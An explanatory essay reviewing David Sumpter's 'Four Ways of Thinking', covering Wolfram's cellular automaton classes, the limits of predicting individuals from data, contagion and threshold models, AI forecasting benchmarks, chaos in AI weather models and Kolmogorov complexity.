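# David Sumpter's "Four Ways of Thinking" and the limits of prediction and AI

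## What are the four ways of thinking, and where do they come from?

*Four Ways of Thinking* (2023) is a popular mathematics book by David Sumpter, professor of applied mathematics at Uppsala University in Sweden. Sumpter studies how animals and people behave in groups, from fish schools and ant colonies to segregation in society. His earlier book *Outnumbered* (2018) is about the algorithms behind social media and search. *Four Ways of Thinking* divides reasoning about the world into statistical, interactive, chaotic and complex thinking, and devotes one part to each.

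All four parts of the book include memoir from Sumpter's time in the 1990s at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico for complex systems. He uses invented friends to present everyday problems and tells the history through portraits of scientists, among them Ronald Fisher, who shaped modern statistics, Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, and the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. Much of the mathematics is not in the book but on a companion website, whose contents list, *Four Ways* (2023), has eighteen lessons. Sumpter wrote them for students, teachers and people who use statistics or computing at work, and many include code to run.

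### The four ways

Statistical thinking means learning about a population from averages, variation and correlations in data. In an Oxford public lecture on his book *Four Ways of Thinking* (2023), Sumpter discussed Fisher's test of whether a person can taste if the milk went into the cup before the tea. Fisher's published design had eight cups, four of each kind, and the taster had to pick out the four with milk first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so a guesser has a one in 70 chance of getting them all right. Sumpter also gives the example of football clubs using statistics to decide which players to sign. Statistical answers describe groups and long runs of cases, so they can show that players with a certain record tend to do well but leave much uncertain about any one player.

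Interactive thinking explains a system from the bottom up, by the rules through which its parts affect one another. Applause is a convenient case. In the companion lesson *The social epidemic*, Sumpter starts from the standard model of an infectious disease and adapts it to behaviour that people catch from each other. Let S be the share of an audience that has not yet clapped, I the share now clapping and R the share that has stopped. Then the clapping share changes at the rate

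dI/dt = bSI − cI − dIR

The term bSI stands for silent people who join in because others are clapping, and cI for people who stop of their own accord. Sumpter adds dIR, for people who stop because others have stopped. Clapping spreads as long as bS is larger than c + dR. With the lesson's values (b = 3.5, c = 1, d = 1), a few clappers in a silent hall set off a wave, since bS is about 3.5 and c + dR is about 1. As S shrinks and R grows, bS falls below c + dR and the applause dies away. This way of thinking explains behaviour through a mechanism, often one with a threshold. Sumpter also applies it to bickering between partners, where what each person says depends on what the other has just said.

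Chaotic thinking is reasoning about systems in which small differences grow until prediction fails. The weather is the usual example. According to the Kirkus review of the book, forecasts are reliable for only about a week, however much data the computers have. This kind of thinking gives an estimate of how far ahead it is worth planning. Sumpter also draws a personal lesson from it about learning to let go.

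Complex thinking is the hardest of the four to define. It looks for the shortest description that reproduces a pattern the other three ways do not capture, an idea Sumpter takes from Kolmogorov. That description need not include a forecast. Sumpter's example in the lecture is a football team organising an attack. In the book, according to Kirkus, the search becomes one of "finding the stories which help us to better understand ourselves", which is quite different from a mathematical definition.

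### A row of cells

The number four comes from physics and computing. In *Patterns*, a passage in the book about the scheme's origins, Sumpter traces it to a 1984 article by Stephen Wolfram, then a twenty-four-year-old theoretical physicist. Wolfram was running computer simulations of cellular automata, though the simplest kind, elementary cellular automata, need only pencil and paper.

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step all the cells update together, each according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. These three values can be combined in eight ways, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Some rules are copies of others with left and right, or 0 and 1, swapped. Counting such copies as one rule leaves 88 distinct rules, according to *Classification of Cellular Automata based on the Hamming distance*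 (2024).

Wolfram numbered the rules by writing the eight outputs in a fixed order and reading them as a binary number. Rule 110 is this one:

| Neighbourhood | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In words, a cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, except where all three cells are 1.

The first row has a single 1 among 0s. The cell to the left of the 1 has the neighbourhood 001, so it becomes 1. The 1 has the neighbourhood 010 and stays 1, and the cell to its right has 100 and stays 0. The new row is 11. The next step gives 111. The middle cell now has the neighbourhood 111, so it becomes 0, and the next row is 1101. Three more steps give the last three lines below.

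```
      1
     11
    111
   1101
  11111
 110001
1110011
```

The pattern keeps growing to the left, and orderly stretches mix with disorderly ones. It takes 2,780 steps to settle into a predictable form, according to *A Mathematician Looks at Wolfram's New Kind of Science*, Lawrence Gray's 2003 review of Wolfram's 2002 book on these systems.

### Wolfram's four classes

For *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata* (1984), Wolfram ran a large sample of rules from random starting rows. Most of the rules had wider neighbourhoods or more values per cell. He sorted pictures like this one by eye into four classes and, for each class, described what determines a cell's value far into the future. The example rules in the table are ones Gray uses.

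| Class | Long-run pattern | Example, from a single 1 | What determines a cell's later value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, stable | Every cell the same | Rule 254: 1, 111, 11111 | The rule alone, for almost every start |
| II, periodic | Separate fixed or repeating structures | Rule 178: 1, 101, 10101 | Starting values in a limited region |
| III, chaotic | No visible order or repetition | Rule 30: 1, 111, 11001 | An ever wider stretch of starting values |
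| IV, complex | Local structures, some long-lived, that move and collide | Rule 110: 1, 11, 111 | Many starting values, apparently with no shortcut past running the rule |

A rule's class becomes clear only in the long run. Rules 254 and 30 both begin 1, 111, but Rule 254 goes on to fill the row with 1s, while Rule 30 produces a sequence irregular enough that the program Mathematica has used it to generate random numbers.

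Rule 110 is now the standard example of class IV, but in 1984 Wolfram put all the elementary rules in the other three classes. *Wolfram's Classification and Computation in Cellular Automata Classes III and IV* (2012) reports that he early on considered such rules too simple for universal computation, the ability to carry out any calculation a computer can. Wolfram later conjectured that Rule 110 was capable of it, and Matthew Cook, then his employee, proved this in the 1990s. Complex rules are rare, making up at most 7 per cent of the rules in each of the four families that Wolfram tabulated in 1984. The chaotic share rose from a quarter to nearly three quarters as the neighbourhoods grew wider.

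The code in Sumpter's companion lesson on the complex class, *I, II, III, IV*, produces none of this. It takes the eight outputs in the same order as the table for Rule 110 above, but its list is 1,0,1,1,0,0,1,0, which is Rule 178. The screen fills with a checkerboard of alternating 0s and 1s. Gray and *A Note on Elementary Cellular Automata Classification* (2013) both put Rule 178 in class II. The image file beside the code is named Rule110, so this is almost certainly a slip, and replacing the list with 0,1,1,0,1,1,1,0 fixes it.

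### From patterns to ways of thinking

Sumpter credits Wolfram with the hypothesis that every process, "biological or physical, personal or social", belongs to one of the four classes. Wolfram is more guarded in the introduction to the 1984 paper, where he suggests that many, perhaps all, cellular automata fall into four classes, and that complex physical and biological systems may behave in the same ways. He does not mention personal or social life there, and he warns that the paper contains many conjectures and is not rigorous.

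The book illustrates each type of behavior with everyday examples. A line of toppled dominoes and a dog asleep after a walk are stable. A chef's knife going up and down and the daily round of meals, work and television are periodic. Dice and boiling pasta water are chaotic. Friendships, governments and brains are complex.

Sumpter then matches each kind of behaviour to a way of thinking. Stable behaviour goes with statistical thinking, because averages describe a settled system well. Periodic behaviour, such as the rise and fall in numbers of rabbits and foxes, goes with interactive thinking, because an average hides the swings and one has to ask how the rabbits and foxes affect each other. Kirkus Reviews retells an anecdote from the book in which a professor called Parker applies this distinction to economics. Parker argues that Adam Smith expected markets to reach equilibrium and stay there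 because he thought in stable terms, and that he missed the way people follow one another like herd animals. Chaotic and complex behaviour go with chaotic and complex thinking.

This step from how a system behaves to which method one should use on it is an analogy with no theorem behind it, and Sumpter's own examples fit it loosely. He classes dice as chaotic, yet a thousand rolls of a die are well suited to statistics. The applause model is interactive, but it ends in a silent hall, which is as stable as fallen dominoes. Every cellular automaton is also an interactive model, since it consists only of rules for how neighbours affect each other, so Rule 254 and Rule 30 are as bottom-up as Rule 178.

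### Objections

Cosma Shalizi attacks the classes themselves in *A Rare Blend of Monster Raving Egomania and Utter Batshit Insanity*, another review of the 2002 book. He writes that no one, including Wolfram, ever managed to make the scheme more precise, and that it has proved "basically worthless for understanding what CAs do". Shalizi acknowledges a grievance, since lawyers for Wolfram's company once threatened to sue him over a citation. He also slightly overstates his point. Karel Culik and Sheng Yu did produce a formal version that, according to *On the classifiability of Cellular Automata*, clearly divides all automata into four classes. But no general procedure can determine which class a given rule belongs to, so the formal version is of little help in classifying a particular rule.

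Gray's criticism is more useful because he gives examples. In Rule 184, each 1 acts like a car that moves one cell to the right whenever that cell is free. Depending on the starting row, the pattern can look like class I, class II or something closer to class III. Some two-dimensional automata fit none of the classes. Gray describes one in which a random speckle of two colours gathers into larger and larger patches, and he drily suggests that it needs a Class 5. Class III also groups rules that differ in predictability, which matters most to a forecaster. Rule 90 looks as disordered as Rule 30 from most starting rows, but there is an easy formula for any later row of Rule 90 and no known formula for Rule 30.

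In another of Gray's cases, a dead cell on a square grid comes alive if at least two of its four neighbours are alive, and live cells never die. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells with 3 per cent alive at random, the system usually freezes within about 60 steps into scattered islands, which is class II behaviour. With 5 per cent alive, the islands usually grow until they fill the grid, which is class I. On a large enough grid, even the sparse start fills up completely, so some experimenters were wrong to conclude that a critical density separated the two outcomes. The class they observed depended on how large a grid their computer could handle. This ought to worry anyone who wants to classify societies, because nobody can rerun a marriage or an economy at a larger scale to check.

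Another possible complaint about Sumpter's book is that its publicity promises too much. Penguin's page for *Four Ways of Thinking* advertises "four easily applied approaches to our problems" that can change readers' lives, and the London School of Economics' description of Sumpter's talk *Four ways of thinking* (2023) extends the promise to "every conundrum". Reviewers praised the book on other grounds. Steven Poole in the Guardian found it "eccentrically fascinating and enjoyable", in a line reprinted on Penguin's *David Sumpter* page. Kirkus Reviews says it is not a self-improvement guide and recommends it as a fairly clear-headed survey of popular mathematics, which seems a better description of the contents. Advertising the four ways of thinking as a method for bickering less, however, requires evidence that people who use them do bicker less.

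The best reply on Sumpter's behalf is that a guide to choosing methods needs much less precision than a classification theorem. Suppose a football manager's defence keeps letting in goals. The manager can compare the defenders' individual records, or study how each one moves when a teammate leaves a gap. The manager doesn't need to know which of Wolfram's classes a defence belongs to in order to see that the second option exists, and that the fault may lie in how the players respond to each other rather than in any one of them. If the chosen method doesn't work, the manager can try another. Even Gray accepts that the classes remain useful for describing general features of how automata behave, and choosing a method requires only a rough description.

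This reply requires Sumpter to give up the claim that everything people see or do falls into one of four categories, and with it any special reason for the number four. A fifth way of thinking would then not undermine the guide, and applying two ways to the same problem would often be better than applying one.

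## How well can data predict people and societies?

Sumpter uses grit, the habit of sticking at long-term goals, as one example of what averages leave out. The psychologist Angela Duckworth made grit famous as a key to success, but Sumpter says it explains about 4 per cent of the variation between individuals (statisticians call this share R squared, or R²). A result like this can hold up in other large studies and still be of little use to anyone making a decision about one person.

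Suppose the marks in an exam have a standard deviation of 10. Someone who knows nothing about the students predicts the average for all of them and is typically out by 10 marks. Knowing each student's grit removes 4 per cent of the squared error. That leaves 96 per cent, and the square root of 0.96 is about 0.98, so the typical error falls from 10 marks to 9.8. R² is also the square of the correlation, which is therefore 0.2. If grit and marks both follow a normal distribution, the chance that the grittier of two students does better is

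1/2 + arcsin(0.2)/π ≈ 0.56

A coin toss would give 0.50.

Data can predict a group's average more accurately than an individual's result. Students one standard deviation above average in grit should score about two marks higher on average. In a group of a thousand such students, individual differences from the prediction nearly cancel out, so the group's average will usually be within half a mark of it.

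For exams, the figure may be even lower than 4 per cent. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study of twins in which grit was related to only 0.5 per cent of the differences in exam performance, against about 6 per cent for personality as a whole. At 0.5 per cent, the grittier of two students does better 52 per cent of the time. The researchers thought such a weak relationship should worry the policymakers promoting grit in British and American schools.

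### When people affect each other

The surprises cancel out only if they are independent, meaning that one student's bad morning doesn't spoil anyone else's. When people copy each other, the surprises can add up instead, and you can no longer predict what the crowd will do from how the average person behaves.

The applause model has a term for people who stop because others have stopped. Without that term, it is the standard model of how a disease spreads, and it can describe any trend that people catch from each other. If S is the share of people yet to catch the trend and I is the share who have it, then I changes at the rate bSI − cI, where b sets how fast people catch the trend and c how fast they drop it. The trend therefore grows while S is above c/b, which *The social epidemic* identifies with herd immunity. Works on the lesson's reading list apply models of this kind to dog breeds,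 laughter, smoking and divorce.

How far a trend spreads depends on the ratio b/c, which is roughly the number of people the first person with the trend passes it on to. If a handful of people start a trend, it dies out when the ratio is 0.9. At 1.1 it eventually reaches about 18 per cent of the population, and at 1.5 about 58 per cent. People in the first two cases differ only slightly in how likely they are to pass the trend on, and a survey of their tastes might well miss the difference.

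In this model a single enthusiast can be enough. The ant model, which Sumpter developed with the biologist Madeleine Beekman, requires a critical mass. Its companion lesson, *More than the sum of its parts*, divides a colony into ants looking for food (L), ants that have found it (F) and ants at rest. A searching ant joins the others only after meeting two that have found food, so the gain depends on F squared:

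dF/dt = bLF² − cF

The term cF stands for ants that retire to rest. F grows only if it is above c/(bL). With b = 0.001, L = 100 searching ants and c = 0.5, that threshold is 5 ants.

| Ants at the food | Gain, bLF² | Loss, cF | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 3.0 | +0.6 |

The four ants dwindle to none, while the six grow to more than fifty before the searchers run short. Two groups of three, each at its own food source with 100 searchers nearby, both die out, even though they total six ants. The average starting number doesn't predict these outcomes either. Two colonies that start with 4 and 6 ants have an average of 5, which the model leaves exactly balanced, yet the first fails and the second takes off. Small differences matter only near this threshold, so this is not sensitive dependence, and starts of 2 and 3 ants end the same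 way.

The lesson uses shares of the colony instead of counts. With b = 8 and c = 0.4, if 10 per cent of the ants start at the food, that share grows. When b falls to 3.5, a starting share of 10 per cent dies out, but one of 25 per cent still grows. At b = 1 no starting share can grow, because L times F would have to exceed 0.4, and the product of two shares that sum to at most 1 is never above 0.25.

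Both lessons contain a mathematical error. The ant page prints a minus sign before the gain in F, which would make the number of ants at the food fall from any starting value. The page's source code correctly has a plus sign. The epidemic page gives b > 0.9999c as the condition for growth when S is 0.9999, but the correct condition is 0.9999b > c.

### Would more data help?

One objection to the grit example is that grit is a single number from a questionnaire, and that a hundred such numbers, or ten thousand, might be enough to predict a person. Two well-known studies tested versions of this idea before today's AI systems existed.

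The first concerned COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Courts had used it on more than a million offenders, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) recruited 400 people online and showed each 50 short descriptions of real defendants, giving sex, age, current charge and previous offences. Participants correctly predicted whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years 62 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS. A simple formula using only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS with its 137 pieces of information.

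Since 48 per cent of the defendants reoffended, predicting that nobody would is right 52 per cent of the time. The other 135 pieces of information therefore added very little accuracy. The evidence is less clear for Sumpter's 2018 view that algorithms predict no better than people. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, but they pointed out that the original participants had learned after every answer whether they were right, which judges rarely do. In three other sets of cases, the algorithms predicted better than people. For one of these, the researchers gave people ten further facts about each offender, such as employment and drug use, and asked them to judge the risk. The half they rated riskiest contained 58 per cent of those who later returned to prison, compared with the 50 per cent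 expected from a random half. The figure was 74 per cent for an existing risk checklist and 80 per cent for the researchers' own statistical model. Extra information can therefore improve predictions when a statistical model weighs it.

The second study had far more data. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used a long-running survey of American families to predict six outcomes in the lives of children and their parents. To predict school grades at age 15, the teams had 12,942 pieces of information per family, gathered from birth to age 9, and the grades of 2,121 children to learn from. The researchers then tested the predictions on other children. The best R² for grades was 0.19, and for all six outcomes the best models only slightly beat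 a simple benchmark. The errors depended much more on which family a team was predicting than on the technique it used. Grit itself was one of the six outcomes, and it was also hard to predict.

To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many whose children had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. Their explanation rests on a piece of algebra. Let X be everything recorded about a child, Y the child's later grades and f(X) the prediction. Then the average squared error splits into two parts:

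E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

The first part, irreducible error, is how much the grades of children with identical records differ. The second, learning error, is how far the prediction is from the true average grade for such children.

The interviews gave examples of the first kind. Bella's father died after the last survey used for prediction, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 for Charles, but he reported 1.75 for a term he spent attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. Hennessey had ticked "not very close", the lowest answer, for her relationship with her mother, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning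 when she was small, but the surveys had not measured her social network.

"More data" can mean more children or more questions about each child. Adding children reduces the learning error but not the irreducible error. More questions can reduce the irreducible error, but they also multiply the combinations a model has to learn about. If each of the 12,942 items were a yes-or-no answer, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² possible sets of answers, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Even with only 1,000 items, and only the effects of single items and pairs, a model would have 500,500 quantities to estimate.

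The error is "irreducible" only for a fixed list of questions. A later survey, for example, would have recorded the death of Bella's father. The interviews can't show how much of the missing accuracy comes from each cause. It is also easy to find a reason for bad grades when you already know about them, so Lundberg and colleagues kept the grades from the lead interviewer. They say their pessimism probably doesn't apply to outcomes that closely follow an earlier measurement of the same thing, or to forecasts over very short periods, such as a day.

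A newer study, *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* (April 2026), reported even less accurate predictions. Demographers trained several machine-learning methods to predict individuals' lifespans from basic social and demographic facts. The best method reached an R² of 0.013, and most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82 years. Predictions from medical records might be more accurate. The table puts these results on the scale used for grit, and its last column again assumes normal distributions.

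| What was predicted | R² | Fall in typical error | Chance of ranking two people correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam results from grit, twin study | 0.005 | 0.3% | 52% |
| Lifespan from social facts | 0.013 | 0.7% | 54% |
| Success from grit, Sumpter's figure | 0.04 | 2% | 56% |
| Grades at 15, best model | 0.19 | 10% | 64% |

Ranking two people correctly nine times out of ten would take an R² of about 0.9.

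### Elections and AI forecasters

Individual voters are as hard to predict as anyone else, but their totals are easier because individual surprises cancel out. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, every forecaster and betting market listed in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) gave the Democrats at least an 84 per cent chance of winning the House of Representatives. They won it comfortably. Morris's own model was the most confident, at 98 per cent, though one election can't show whether 98 was a better estimate than 84. Election forecasters also benefit from both of the exceptions that Lundberg and colleagues allow, because a poll asks people about the very thing they are going to do, often only days before they do it.

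The information used to make predictions goes out of date. A New York Times analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that betting markets did no better than election forecasts for most of the race and pulled ahead only near the end, when the polls had become outdated.

AI systems now compete with skilled people on questions of this sort. Most are built on large language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They are usually then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. It uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event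 happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent for something that happens scores 0.09, and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led the models by 0.017 points, about a year's progress for the models, and projected parity for November. In July, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above them for the first time on questions taken from prediction platforms, which more often concern one-off events.

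Good Judgment, which has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed this in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the human forecasts dated from July 2024 and came from people working largely alone, while superforecasters do best in teams that update their forecasts. It also argued that AI systems may be copying market prices. One older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

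Tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid the problem of old human forecasts by having professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same new questions, with the professionals' answers hidden from the bots. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best bots trailed the professionals by 20.03 points per question. By spring 2026 the gap was 1.25 points over 99 questions, which Metaculus reported was too small to rule out chance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports a gap of 0.26 points. Professionals still took the top four places in the summer, but only those four beat every bot, down from nine of the ten professionals in the spring.

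Some forecasters have changed their minds as a result. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, and that judgement matters less than it seemed to (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). People often use judgement because they lack the time for proper analysis. An AI system can do a week's research in half an hour. For one question, an AI agent worked through Ethiopian election results published in Amharic. De Neufville works with Preseen, which built the agent, but the Metaculus results support the general point.

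A harder test keeps models from relying on what they remember about the events. In *SocietyBench*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) changed every name and shifted every date in five real social events, then asked six leading models how each story would continue. The best model scored 75 out of 100, where a trivial answer scores 50. Five events are too few to settle much, and performance varied a lot between them.

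These results show that skilled people have no clear lead over machines in forecasting public events, but they don't show that Bella's grades are predictable. A machine that matches the best human forecasters still makes errors about as large as theirs, and most of the tournament questions concern things such as elections and company figures, a few months ahead at most. The results do suggest that statistical thinking works on more kinds of problem than Sumpter's division implies. According to de Neufville, much of the bots' advantage comes from checking how often similar things have happened before, and they do this for wars and elections, where people plainly affect each other.

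### Explaining without forecasting

Interactive models might capture what averages miss, but their parameters are hard to estimate early in a trend. At the start almost everyone is still susceptible, so S is close to 1 and the trend grows at a rate of about (b − c)I. Data on how many people currently have the trend can then be used to estimate b − c, but not b and c separately. A trend with b = 1 and c = 0.5 at first grows at the same rate as one with b = 3 and c = 2.5, but the first eventually reaches about 80 per cent of people and the second about 31 per cent. By the time the curves separate, it is too late for a forecast to be of much use.

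Thresholds make this worse. Six ants succeed when b is 0.001, but if the true value is a fifth lower, at 0.0008, the threshold rises to 6.25 ants and the same six fail. An error of that size reverses the forecast, and few people who study fashions or friendships can measure anything precisely enough to avoid one.

A good fit also doesn't prove the mechanism. Divorces may cluster among friends because one couple's separation encourages another's, or because friends tend to be of similar age and income and live in the same town, and so divorce for the same reasons. Both explanations can produce the same curve. Even a model that correctly explains why dog breeds go in and out of fashion can't predict which breed will be next, because nobody knows a breed's b until people have started buying the dogs.

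An interactive model can make a conditional prediction about what would happen if someone changed something. The grit correlation can't do this on its own, since training pupils to be grittier may not raise their marks. The ant model implies that adding two ants to a group of four will rescue it, while adding two to a group of two will not. An experimenter could check that in an afternoon, even if nobody can predict which food the ants will find on their own.

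## Do chaos and complexity set limits that AI cannot pass?

In a chaotic system, a small difference in the starting numbers matters almost everywhere, not only near a threshold as in the ant model. Even a one-line rule called the logistic map produces this sensitive dependence. It starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces x with 4x(1 − x). The table shows the results for two starting values that differ by one millionth.

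| Step | Starting at 0.3 | Starting at 0.300001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.08795 | 0.08793 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 | 0.0005 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 | 0.909 |

On average the gap doubles at each step. If x = sin²θ, then 4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle and any error in it. Twenty doublings multiply an error by about a million. Measuring the start ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only log₂10 ≈ 3.3 steps. A cleverer forecaster can't do better, because both starting values fit the same measurement but lead to different answers. Averages are still easy to predict. From almost any start, x spends about a fifth of its time above 0.9.

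Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, came across the same problem in 1961. According to Campbell (2025), he re-ran a weather program but entered one of its dozen variables as .506 instead of .506127, and got a dramatically different forecast. Lorenz later described chaos as the case where "the approximate present does not approximately determine the future" (quoted in Boeing, 2015).

Sumpter's companion lesson *The butterfly effect* covers the three equations that Lorenz published in 1963:

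dX/dt = s(Y − X)  
dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ  
dZ/dt = XY − bZ

Sumpter reads them loosely as the weather on a tropical island, with X as the strength of the breeze, Y as a temperature difference between air currents and Z as a distortion of the temperature between land and air. With s = 10, r = 28 and b = 8/3, the values never settle down or repeat. Ellen Fetter, who worked with Lorenz, plotted each peak of Z against the next one, and the points formed a tent shape. The sides of the tent are steep, so two nearly equal peaks lead to peaks that are further apart. Sumpter writes that small distortions typically double, but the growth is in the gaps between nearby peaks, not in the peaks themselves. The peaks in his plot all lie between 27 and 52, so a peak of 30 could not double.

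The book links chaos to entropy, Shannon's measure of how unpredictable a message is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin gives 1 bit of information per toss, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives 0.47, and a two-headed coin gives none. Suppose we run the logistic map and record 1 whenever x is above a half and 0 otherwise. From almost every start, the record has the same statistics as fair coin tosses, so the forecaster needs to know one more bit in advance for each step. A measurement accurate to one part in a million supplies about 20 bits, which is why the forecast lasts about 20 steps.

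### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

In a passage from the book on the website Proyecto Eden 3 Esferas, Sumpter describes chaos as "our inability to predict if it will rain tomorrow or not", at least in London. Forecasters can predict further ahead than that, and AI has recently helped them. Google DeepMind's model forecasts hurricanes three days ahead as well as earlier models did two days ahead, according to the AFP report *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (eNCA, 2026). When Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October 2026, conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed from the start to the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). The meteorologist Michael Lowry told Meszaros it was the best computer model forecasters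 had ever seen.

One storm is weak evidence, but an average gain of a day is substantial. Forecasters still have to decide which models to trust, because individual models can "wildly flip their tracks" from one run to the next, as Dan Brown of the US National Hurricane Center told AFP.

Physics may set a separate limit, depending on the system. In the logistic map, every tenfold gain in precision extends the forecast by the same 3.3 steps, so there is no final limit. The atmosphere may have one. Small eddies change faster than large weather systems, so the smaller an error is, the faster it grows, and each improvement in measurement adds less time than the last. If one tenfold improvement added four days, the next two and the next one, with the gains continuing to halve, no number of improvements could add more than eight days. Meteorologists call this the real butterfly effect, to distinguish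 it from the simpler chaos in the logistic map.

The usual estimate is that weather can be usefully forecast up to about two weeks ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this limit to a 1966 study in which errors doubled every five days. It also cites a 2019 estimate that cutting today's errors in the starting conditions tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days.

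AI weather models don't seem to fit this picture. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig made tiny changes to the starting state of one such model, Pangu-Weather. The errors grew, so the model was chaotic, but they lacked the very fast early growth of the real butterfly effect. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the training data, which leave out small and fast-changing weather. A model trained on them can learn the average effect of clouds on large weather systems without learning how errors spread from the clouds to those systems.

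The version of Pangu-Weather that advances 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The one-hour version, which was trained on more detailed changes, came much closer to reproducing the butterfly effect but was useful for only 2.0 days. However, it also feeds its output back into itself 24 times as often, which could by itself spoil a forecast. To isolate the cause, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained twelve networks of the same design on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables generally failed to reproduce the butterfly effect, even with the shortest steps. The network given all the variables at the shortest step reproduced something like it, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of the network given the coarsest data.

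Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four newer models that each produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors spread from small scales to large ones as they should, but Chen and colleagues conclude that the models have difficulty reproducing the fast early growth of errors. The evidence for this is thin, because all the forecasts started from a single date and only one of the four models, NeuralGCM, began with small-scale errors low enough to leave much room for growth.

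If a model lacks the butterfly effect, its forecasts of its own simulated weather can't show how far ahead the real atmosphere is predictable. Vonich and Hakim therefore compared forecasts with the real weather of 2020. They repeatedly adjusted the starting state of GraphCast, another AI model from Google DeepMind, to make its forecast match that weather. For 732 starting times, this cut the error at ten days by an average of 86 per cent. In a smaller set with longer adjustments, useful skill lasted 27.5 days. They argued that the atmosphere must be predictable for at least that long, since otherwise no such starting states could exist.

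The method needs to know the later weather to find the starting state, so nobody can forecast with it. Four days ahead, the adjusted states cut the error by 62 per cent in GraphCast but by only 21 per cent in another model, Pangu-Weather. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), Vonich and Hakim left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself. Over ten days this cut the error by 76 per cent, almost as much as the 79 per cent they got from adjusting the starting state. The original improvement may therefore have come partly from compensating for GraphCast's faults, or from fitting 10.8 million adjustable numbers to one particular stretch of weather. They now say they are uncertain whether the 30-day result reveals a longer natural limit.

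AI has extended how far ahead current methods can forecast, by about a day for hurricanes, but these gains are still at lead times well under two weeks. Whether the physical limit is 15 days or 30 is still unknown. If there is a limit, it applies to every forecaster, because two atmospheres that no instrument can tell apart will eventually have different weather.

### The shortest description

Entropy has a blind spot. If you count the digits in a long sequence from Rule 30, you get about as many 0s as 1s, just as you would from a coin, although a simple rule produced every digit. Kolmogorov's measure can tell the two apart. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is

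K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}

where U is a fixed computer, p is a program that prints x and stops, and |p| is the program's length in bits. Switching to another programming language changes K by no more than a fixed amount, whatever the string.

| 1,000 digits | Entropy per digit, from counts | Shortest program |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 bits | Short: print 0 a thousand times |
| Coin tosses | About 1 bit | Almost certainly close to 1,000 bits |
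| Centre column of Rule 30 | About 1 bit | Short: run the rule from a single 1 and print the middle cell |

The middle row follows from counting. There are far fewer short programs than strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a description ten bits shorter than itself.

Someone who suspected that an elementary automaton had produced the third string could quickly find the right rule by trying all 256. No such search works for every string. Suppose a program could calculate K for any string. You could then add a few lines that go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is above a billion bits. The whole program would be much shorter than a billion bits, yet it would print a string that no program that short can print. (If the program for K were longer than that, you could choose a larger number.) This contradiction means no program can calculate K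 for every string.

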